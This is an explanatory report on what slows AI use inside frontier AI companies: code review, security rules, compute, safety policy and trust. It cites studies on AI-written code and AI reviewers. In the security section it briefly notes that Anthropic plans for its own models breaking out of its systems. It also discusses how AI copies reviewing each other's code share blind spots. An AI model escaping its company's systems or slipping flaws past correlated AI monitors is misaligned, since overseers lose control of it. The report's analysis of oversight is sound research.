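# What slows the use of AI inside AI companies: review, security, computing power, safety policy and trust

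## What does it mean to say that AI companies adopt AI without friction?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Their staff do AI research and development (R&D), which ranges from writing training code to choosing experiments. In the last two years, they have given a growing share of this work to AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for instance to write a program, run it and fix what breaks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026.

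How fast AI improves depends partly on how completely AI companies can use AI in their own research. Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that they can do so almost immediately. The objection is that these companies have frictions of their own, meaning anything in their rules, habits or resources that delays or limits the use of an AI system already able to do the work. There are at least five possible sources of friction in an AI company. Engineers review code before they merge it. Security rules keep people and agents out of certain systems. Teams compete for computing power, or "compute". Internal safety policies can hold up a model or an experiment, and researchers may not want an agent to run an important experiment.

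### The claim and the people who hold it

The low-friction claim is that AI companies may automate their own research before anyone automates medicine or law, because they build the tools, understand the work the tools must do, and can start without anyone's permission.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave a median of about three years, partly because he expected AI research to be automated first. He argued that researchers are best placed to use AI in their own work because they understand their tasks and workflow, that "there aren't going to be delays to rolling it out", and that they don't have to find customers.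 He added that AI research is largely text and code, which suits language models, and that a company paying an engineer $500,000 a year has an unusually strong motive to double that engineer's output. He guessed that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI R&D.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, turns the same idea into a story. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research because it expects to move faster the more of its R&D cycle it automates. The scenario's summary leaves little time for slow committee decisions, since companies have expert-level systems early in 2027, those systems automate AI research, and vastly superhuman AI follows by the end of that year.

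Davidson's remark about roll-out concerns know-how and customers, not regulators. The point about permission comes from part 1 of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast AI changes the world. He writes that regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks could keep advanced AI out of the economy for decades while capabilities improve rapidly. In the same report, he counts AI as able to "readily perform" a task if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organisation could finish them within a year by making them a priority. His measure of capability therefore allows up to a year of organisational adjustment before anyone uses the AI. A year is short compared with the decades that new technologies have usually needed, but it is a third of a three-year transition.

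In reply, he told 80,000 Hours that people used to spend decades rearranging their work so that a fairly dumb technology could take over a separate piece of it. If AI improves fast enough, he argues, nobody will have time for that, and the system that finally takes over 20% of someone's job will understand the entire workflow and nearly be able to do the rest. On this view, friction mostly slows mediocre AI. That is plausible for adjustments people make because the tool is clumsy, but less plausible for security rules, which may well get stricter as the tool gets better.

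*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that AI adoption is slow. They distinguish new AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. They argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Electric dynamos brought little visible gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, workflow and training around electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators slow adoption further, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices.

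Most of this is compatible with Davidson's view. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because they think AI's benefits and risks come from its use across society. They claim less about AI research itself. They allow that recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, repeatedly) may be possible, and think a gradual rise in automation is more likely than a sudden jump. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI company resembles Edison's customers or Edison. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down in a form a machine could learn from. An AI company has less of this problem than a hospital, since so much of its work already exists as code, logs and documents. But some of its knowledge is still tacit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026)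 note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who watch over large training runs rely on heuristics and improvised interventions.

AI companies don't need approval from a regulator like the FDA to use their own research tools. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a licence to use AI in AI research, or makes a researcher wait for an official before an agent starts an experiment. But as of late 2026, companies do face some regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models, and to comply with it. This makes a company's own safety policy legally binding for as long as the company keeps that policy. The companies must also regularly send a state office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal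 use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian approach and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and it commits them to assess severe risks during development as well as at release. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that stays in-house largely escapes them. The reporting duties also tell outsiders little about how much AI research is automated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies disclose how much R&D they delegate to agents only voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. Chan and colleagues still list a mandatory minimum of human involvement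 among the decisions that policymakers have yet to make.

### One project, from idea to decision

Suppose a researcher suspects that training a model on its data in a different order would make it better at mathematics. Seven things have to happen before the company knows whether to act on that hunch, and the frictions arise at different points.

It begins with the idea, and AI can already help at this stage. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is little friction here, though security rules can still matter. An agent without access to another team's unpublished results may propose something that colleagues have already tried and abandoned.

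Next, an agent writes a program that reorders the data and a test that measures the effect. How much the agent can do depends on which parts of the codebase it can open, which datasets it can read and which passwords it has. The company's safety policy also affected the project before it began, because the policy governs internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it). If the newest model has not yet been tested, the researcher works with the previous one.

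The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author checks the change before anyone merges it. An agent may have written the program in twenty minutes, but it could easily be the next day before anyone reviews it.

Once the code is ready, the team asks for compute. It competes for chips with other teams and with customers who pay to use the company's released models. A small test may start at once because it needs little compute, but a large one can wait in a queue.

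The training run starts next. A training run is one execution of the process that produces or improves a model, and it can cost anything from a few dollars to hundreds of millions. Someone has to spread the work across many machines and watch for signs of failure. The researcher also has to decide whether to trust an agent to launch, restart and stop the job overnight with nobody watching. Anthropic gives an example of an engineer trusting Claude with this kind of access. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and the engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. If the engineer had withheld access to the cluster, the jobs would have kept crashing even though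 the model was just as capable.

Somebody then interprets the results. The score may have risen because of the new order, or because some test questions had leaked into the training data. An agent can draw the charts and compare the runs, but a researcher who doubts its analysis will repeat part of it by hand, which reduces the time saved.

The last step is to decide whether to drop the idea, try it at a larger scale, or build it into the company's next big model. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting, which means choosing the questions and experiments, from authorisation, which means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they turned out to be wrong. Examples of such steps are a costly training run and the deployment of a model. In their account, people still make these go/no-go decisions, namely chief executives, chief scientists, the officers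 responsible for safety policy, and safety and security committees. Safety policy and trust both affect this stage, which may be the hardest to speed up because the people who decide are few and busy.

Claude sessions sit idle waiting for human input around 80% of the time, according to an Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The figure shows that people, rather than the model's speed, set the pace in a typical session. It does not show that research could go five times faster. An idle session uses few resources, and an engineer who keeps ten open can be fully occupied while most of them wait.

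### Two things that look like friction

A project can be delayed for reasons that no reform of the organisation would fix, such as the model being unable to do the work. Favaro and Clark say that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short in choosing goals. Anthropic tested a similar skill using real research sessions. It took 129 moments where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice was weak. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. On these results,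 a company that leaves direction to its researchers is mostly dividing the work sensibly, and the time they take shouldn't be counted as friction.

Review is harder to classify. Engineers check an agent's code partly because agents make mistakes, and a check that catches a serious bug makes up for something the agent lacked. If the code was fine, the hours it spent waiting were friction, but nobody could have known that without checking. As a rough test, a check is friction if the work would arrive sooner and be no worse without it. But companies have to apply this test before they know how good the work is, so two well-run companies could reasonably disagree about how much friction they have.

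The other cause is physical scarcity. Anthropic names chip fabrication, the expansion of power grids and the bandwidth of connections between chips as possible limits on AI progress, and no manager can remove these by changing a policy. Chan and colleagues likewise list "compute bottlenecks" separately from "integration frictions" among the things that could dampen an acceleration. Both can delay a researcher who is waiting for chips. Scarcity limits how many chips the company owns this month, but the chief executive could quickly change how they are divided, including whether a promising experiment waits behind a product launch. The researcher can't tell which of the two is holding her up.

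The distinction between scarcity and friction matters when reading forecasts, because some of the standard replies to sceptics address only scarcity. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, responds to the worry that a fixed stock of chips would hold back even brilliant AI researchers. He argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. By his account, about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so a tenfold gain in algorithms with no new chips would still yield roughly a fivefold improvement overall. Sceptics counter that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which require chips. Davidson gives a similar reply about a shortage of experiments, arguing that huge numbers of AI researchers would plan each one meticulously and get far more information from it. Neither reply addresses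 friction, because even a perfectly planned experiment still has to wait for its reviewer.

### Why a small delay can matter so much

A step that took up a modest part of a project when everything was slow can dominate once the other steps are fast. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they first used to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes *S* times faster:

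S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project lasts ten weeks and coding takes six of them, so *p* is 0.6. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, *s* is 10 and the six weeks shrink to 0.6. The other four weeks don't change, so the project takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take four weeks, so faster coding can never make it more than 2.5 times faster.

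After the change, coding takes up only 13% of the project, so speeding it up further saves little time. Making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten shortens the project from 4.6 weeks to 4.06, while halving the time spent on everything else shortens it to 2.6. But if faster coding produces more code than reviewers can keep up with and adds a week of waiting, the project takes 5.6 weeks and the overall speedup falls from 2.2 times to 1.8.

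This gives companies a growing reason to automate whatever remains. If AI speeds up every step it takes over tenfold, a project that is 60% automated runs 2.2 times faster, one that is 80% automated 3.6 times, and one that is 95% automated 6.9 times. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each further step handed to agents brings a larger gain than the one before, so a company loses more and more by holding back, especially when its competitors don't.

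The formula simplifies laboratory work by treating a project as a fixed sequence of steps. In practice, a researcher can start a second project while the first waits for review, and may choose different projects once coding takes little time. AI can also speed up the steps outside coding. The ceiling of 2.5 therefore applies only to this one project under these assumptions, and a company's total output can't be reliably inferred from it. But the general pattern has already appeared in practice. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company has the capacity to pursue, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck as engineers produce more code.

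## Does code review hold back AI-written code?

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI agents existed. The author submits a change as a "pull request", which bundles the edited files with a short explanation, and a colleague approves it, asks for corrections or turns it down. The colleague looks for bugs, security holes and code that works but that nobody will understand in a year. Review also means that at least one person besides the author knows what the change does, which matters more when the author is an agent.

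In most software, users can catch mistakes that reviewers miss. If an engineer breaks a login page, customers complain within minutes and someone restores the old version. Mistakes in training code are harder to notice because they often produce a slightly worse model instead of a crash. Suppose an agent rewrites the program that feeds text to a model, and the new version accidentally drops the end of every long document. Training starts normally and the usual measures of progress keep improving. Weeks later, the finished model turns out to be poor at long documents, and the team has to find out whether the cause is the data, the model's design, the training method or a bug. A mistake in a test can do more damage, since researchers may spend months building on an idea that only seemed to work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated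 AI Research*, point out that flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and that the company may never detect them.

The more people use the code, the longer it is worth waiting for a review. Suppose one change in 200 contains an error that would ruin a two-week training run, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Reviewing a change then saves an average of 14 × 1/200 × 1/2 = 0.035 days of training, or about 50 minutes. If only one experiment uses the change, waiting a day for a reviewer makes no sense. If 50 experiments use it, the average saving is 1.75 days of training, and the wait is easier to justify.

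Companies seem to treat production code and experimental code differently. Anthropic's figure for how much of its merged code Claude writes covers only code that went into production, and the company mentions scripts and experimental code separately. Calvin French-Owen (2025) writes in *Reflections on OpenAI*, an account of his year as an engineer there, that most ideas start as small experiments and go into a bigger run only if the results look promising. A script that never enters the shared codebase doesn't have to wait for anyone to merge it. So review probably delays a research project mainly when the team wants to move its idea into code that others rely on.

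### Why the wait can grow so suddenly

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. Changes arrive at random moments, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in changes per day. With a capacity of 10 and 5 arrivals, the average time is 1/(10 − 5), or 0.2 days. It rises to one day at 9 arrivals, two days at 9.5 and ten days at 9.9. Above 10, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. A team that receives 12 changes a day adds two to its backlog every day, so after 20 working days it has 40 changes waiting, which is four days' work.

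The wait rises this steeply because reviewers can't use a quiet hour to review changes that haven't arrived yet. If half their time is free, they soon clear the backlog from a busy morning, but if only a tenth is free, that backlog can delay everything for days. When a team goes from 5 changes a day to 9, its output rises by 80%, but each change waits five times as long.

By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement in review can remove most of a long delay if output has only just caught up with capacity. If the team with 9 arrivals raises its capacity from 10 to 12, the average delay falls from a day to a third of a day. Such an improvement won't help much if agents have tripled the number of changes.

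Real teams also differ from the model in ways that shorten the wait. Engineers move urgent changes to the front and work on something else while they wait. Most importantly, reviewers' capacity isn't fixed. A reviewer with 20 changes waiting can read each one half as carefully, which clears the queue but weakens the protection that review provides. A company that reports short waits may have solved its review problem or may have stopped reviewing properly, and telling which requires measuring thoroughness as well as speed.

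### What happened when output rose

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But the figure counts merged code, which has already passed whatever checks Anthropic applies, so review can't have been holding output anywhere near its 2024 level.

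That seems to conflict with the company's description of review as a bottleneck. One explanation is that Anthropic changed how it reviews code. In March 2026, it launched a tool in which several agents look for bugs in each pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and the company was running the tool on nearly every pull request. Only 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the tool arrived, compared with 54% afterwards. A person still had to approve each change. Anthropic sells this tool, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a bug.

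In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic predicts that people will stop writing code entirely and only review it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. The company doesn't publish how long changes wait for review or how many go through unread.

The most detailed figures on both come from an ordinary software company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used which AI tool and when.

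The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two other methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

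The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. In the earlier example, doubling the load from 5 changes a day to 10 would make the queue grow without end. The firm avoided this by reviewing differently:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
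| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, both before and after, so the number of silent approvals rose with the total. Pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the firm began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the firm kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

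They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But engineers only undo a change when somebody notices that it was bad. Customers of a support platform notice bad changes quickly. In a training codebase, the same result could mean that the code was fine or that nobody had found the problems yet, so of all the results, this one applies least well to an AI company.

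The gains in output probably carry over better to frontier AI companies. The company studied paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Frontier AI companies have the same advantages. Developers' output rose about 44% in codebases created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, and much of an AI company's code is recent.

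Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is written. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier. Developers using the most autonomous tools made 180% more commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request. They contributed to 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

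Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They model each stage of production as a combination of what AI has produced and what people add, and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and anything below 1 means that each needs the other. To see how strict 0.25 is, take a single stage, give AI output and human effort equal weight, and multiply the AI output by *x* while human effort stays the same. The stage's output then grows by a factor of:

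Y = (0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI output raises the result by 21%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 26%, which is the most that any increase in AI output can achieve. The human part limits the gain, as in Amdahl's law. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show how a huge increase in code can produce a small increase in software.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to review. Pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their previous level, nearly as much as commits, so most of the loss came after developers had submitted their code. At that stage people review the code, but they also test the software, decide which features to include and choose when to release it. A developer may hold back a release because users don't want a new version every week. AI companies write much of their code for their own researchers, who can use a new tool as soon as it works, and Demirer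 and colleagues didn't study internal software. Their 30% is therefore a poor forecast for an AI company, although the mechanism should apply there too.

### How strictly AI companies review code

The available accounts describe AI companies reviewing code much less strictly than, say, manufacturers of aircraft software do. If their reviews were that strict, agents would soon write more code than they could check. French-Owen left OpenAI in mid-2025 after helping to launch Codex, the company's coding agent, which the team built in seven weeks. He describes a company that strongly favoured action, where whoever planned to do the work usually made the decisions and no central committee approved the design. Nobody enforced a common style across the codebase, and he came across half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues. The automatic tests on the main version of the code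 failed more often than an outsider might expect, and a test run could take around 30 minutes.

French-Owen never mentions code review, so his account offers only indirect evidence about it. A company can tolerate duplicate libraries and still insist that a second person reads every change. But reviewers would normally object to a seventh queue library or a change that breaks the tests, and they evidently didn't do so often. He also wrote before agents produced most of the code.

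By early 2026, at least one OpenAI team had made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote every line of code. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Agents review each change and send it back for revision until all of them approve it. Very few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a slower team.

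People still had to test the product, and their capacity to do so became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave Codex the means to run the app and check its own fixes. They also spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until they handed most of that job to agents as well. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and rules. His argument also depends on mistakes being easy to correct, which is true of an internal app that an agent can repair within the hour but much less true of a training run that started three weeks ago.

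People who work closer to the research also seem to have stopped reading much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. A colleague who posts as "roon" says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first wrote. He thinks people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, says that automatic reviews do much of the checking there and people step in only for exceptions. These are remarks by individuals, and nobody has published the share of training code that a person reads before it is merged. But they suggest that even where a rule requires human approval, the person approving may not read the code closely.

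Researchers can measure code review in open-source projects because these publish their review history, which companies keep private. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects, comparing early 2024, before coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at around 80%. For those with AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clear exception was the 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes.

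Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention, which is plausible. But contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so comments per line would have fallen sharply even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The figures are therefore also consistent with reviewers working about as hard as they did in early 2024.

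Other studies of open-source software found even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments that were recorded. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that some maintainers will have read the code without recording a review. Open-source projects also often depend on one or two volunteers, so a company with hundreds of paid engineers can presumably review more of its code if it wants to.

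Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to deal with this by testing people instead of code. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The team would explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and what the results mean, without help from AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes similar to the oral defence of a thesis. At least one person would have to know the answer for each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one can do that reliably. If the team failed, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work, even internally, until somebody understood it.

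Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would.

The meetings themselves would therefore take little time. Preparing for them would take more, because staff would have to understand everything they might be asked about. An engineer who merges eight times as much code can't explain it all without studying for much longer or relying on good summaries. Comprehension audits would deliberately bring back some of the friction that companies have been removing. No AI company has tried them, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that competition could lead companies to weaken them. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar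 to that of employees, which would make a trial easier, but neither company has agreed to test what its staff understand.

### Whether AI can review AI

Those who think review is a minor friction argue that AI can do the reviewing too. An AI reviewer is available at any hour, and a company can run more copies when more code arrives, so capacity in the queueing formula rises with arrivals. The firm that He and colleagues studied took a similar approach, raising the share of pull requests reviewed by AI from about 19% to 84%.

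The best evidence on what such a reviewer catches comes from Anthropic, which tested whether its automated reviewer would have found the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat product, before release. It would have caught roughly a third. All of these bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so that is a real improvement. But because the test included only bugs that people had missed, it doesn't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past the AI. The test also covered only bugs in a product, where failures are visible, and not bugs in training code.

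More importantly, Anthropic credits the code in question to its engineers and says that Claude is catching mistakes they missed, so the test measured how well AI checks human work. When an agent writes the code, its reviewer may be a copy of the same model, trained on the same data, and may share its misconceptions. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain function shuffles the training data. As author, it will use the function without shuffling the data first, and as reviewer, it won't flag the missing shuffle. The same happens if both copies receive the same ambiguous instruction and interpret it the same way. A second copy is better at catching slips, such as a forgotten special case, because it reads the code afresh.

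The difference matters a lot when a company relies on several AI reviewers. If one reviewer catches 33% of the bugs, 67% get through. Adding a second reviewer that is equally good, but whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would reduce this to 44%, and adding a third would reduce it to 30%. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same bugs, the figure stays close to 67% however many the company adds. None of the studies above measures where real AI reviewers fall between these extremes.

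Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Human review might not meet that demanding standard either. At the firm with the doubling target, people approved half of all pull requests without comment, so the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is often a busy colleague who skims the change. Still, that colleague's mistakes are likely to differ from the model's. People may also get worse at reviewing code if they stop practising. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were less able to read and debug code afterwards.

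Companies can reduce the overlap by using a different model as the reviewer, or by using checks that don't depend on anyone's judgement. For the program that dropped the end of long documents, an automatic test could reveal the error in minutes by running the old and new versions on the same files and comparing how many words each passes to the model. But this works best when a change isn't supposed to alter the result. When a researcher changes the training data on purpose, the numbers will differ anyway, and someone has to judge whether they differ as she intended.

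## What do security rules stop people and agents from touching?

Security rules can prevent an agent from doing work at all, whereas code review delays work it has already done. An agent can't fix a program it can't open, or analyse an experiment whose results are on a machine it can't reach. Most of these rules apply to people too, and many are older than AI agents.

AI companies mainly protect model weights, training clusters and research secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Training clusters are large groups of connected chips that companies use to train and run models. An intruder could copy the weights, tamper with a model or use the chips for something else. Research secrets are the methods that make one company's models better than another's, such as a way to get the same result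 with half the computing power.

Model weights are easier to protect than research secrets because a company can keep them in a few data centres and monitor every route out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, lists 44 ways someone could obtain research secrets. These secrets exist in code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a look at someone's screen can reveal one. To protect them, a company therefore has to restrict what its researchers tell each other.

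The traditional threats are outsiders, from petty criminals to foreign intelligence services, and employees who steal. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also plans for the risks that its own models break out of its systems and that somebody uses an AI model to break in.

### How secure the companies are

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for an AI company's defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each. A company at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 can keep out professional criminals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most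 capable agencies.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard on its own scale that comes closest to RAND's level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added more than 100 controls to protect its model weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted hacking by states. The standard doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

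Level 5 is still a plan. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 personal post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that frontier companies are at least several years away from even a minimal version of it. Some of the hardware RAND recommends doesn't exist yet, and companies would have to give up much of the outside software their researchers use every day. It isn't clear that level 5 requires all this. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would stop the best state hackers.

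*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for security level 5, designed to preserve as much productivity as possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to reach that level. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that level 5 would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. If that is right, no company currently follows the rules that would slow research the most.

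### Approvals, data limits and closed projects

Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, an employee who needs access to model weights has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The wait may be anywhere from a few minutes to overnight, depending on when the right colleague is available, but Anthropic doesn't publish how long approvals take.

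This rule probably affects fewer people than it seems to, because a researcher can ask a model questions or have it write code without being able to copy its weights. The rule matters more to people who modify models or study their inner workings. Anthropic has since reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data, so more of the people who need these systems presumably have to request access each time.

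Limits on outbound data help protect model weights because the weights are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to detect it. A researcher sending out a 100-kilobyte program won't notice the limit, but one moving 500 gigabytes of experimental data would wait over four and a half days.

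Companies don't publish their actual limits, so these numbers only show who would have to wait. The researcher from Apollo expects interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, to suffer especially. Its experiments can produce a lot of data, and a company may refuse to let it out in case it reveals too much about the weights.

Anthropic called its 2025 limits preliminary and wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. By August 2026, it had set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. If an agent on such a cluster needs a software library that the company doesn't already keep inside, it has to wait until somebody approves the source. Engineers can stock popular libraries in advance, so the delay mostly affects people trying something new, which is a large part of what researchers do.

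Limits on outgoing data do little against sabotage, where an attacker wants to corrupt a model rather than steal it. To prevent sabotage, companies would have to restrict incoming data, which the Apollo researcher considers much harder because many experiments need large amounts of outside data. If companies start to take sabotage as seriously as theft, security could slow research considerably more than it does now.

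Companies can protect research secrets by limiting a project to named staff. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its o1 model, under a policy it called "information tenting". Staff also had to be careful about what they discussed in shared offices. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, some employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, and one complained that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined the approach. It also put its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

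All of these details come from a single Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The complaint is still plausible, because researchers outside a project can't learn from its failed experiments, and those inside it can't ask most of their colleagues for advice. These problems are also harder to detect than slow approvals. An approval leaves a record of when someone asked and when someone answered, but nobody records the time lost when two teams unknowingly run the same failed experiment.

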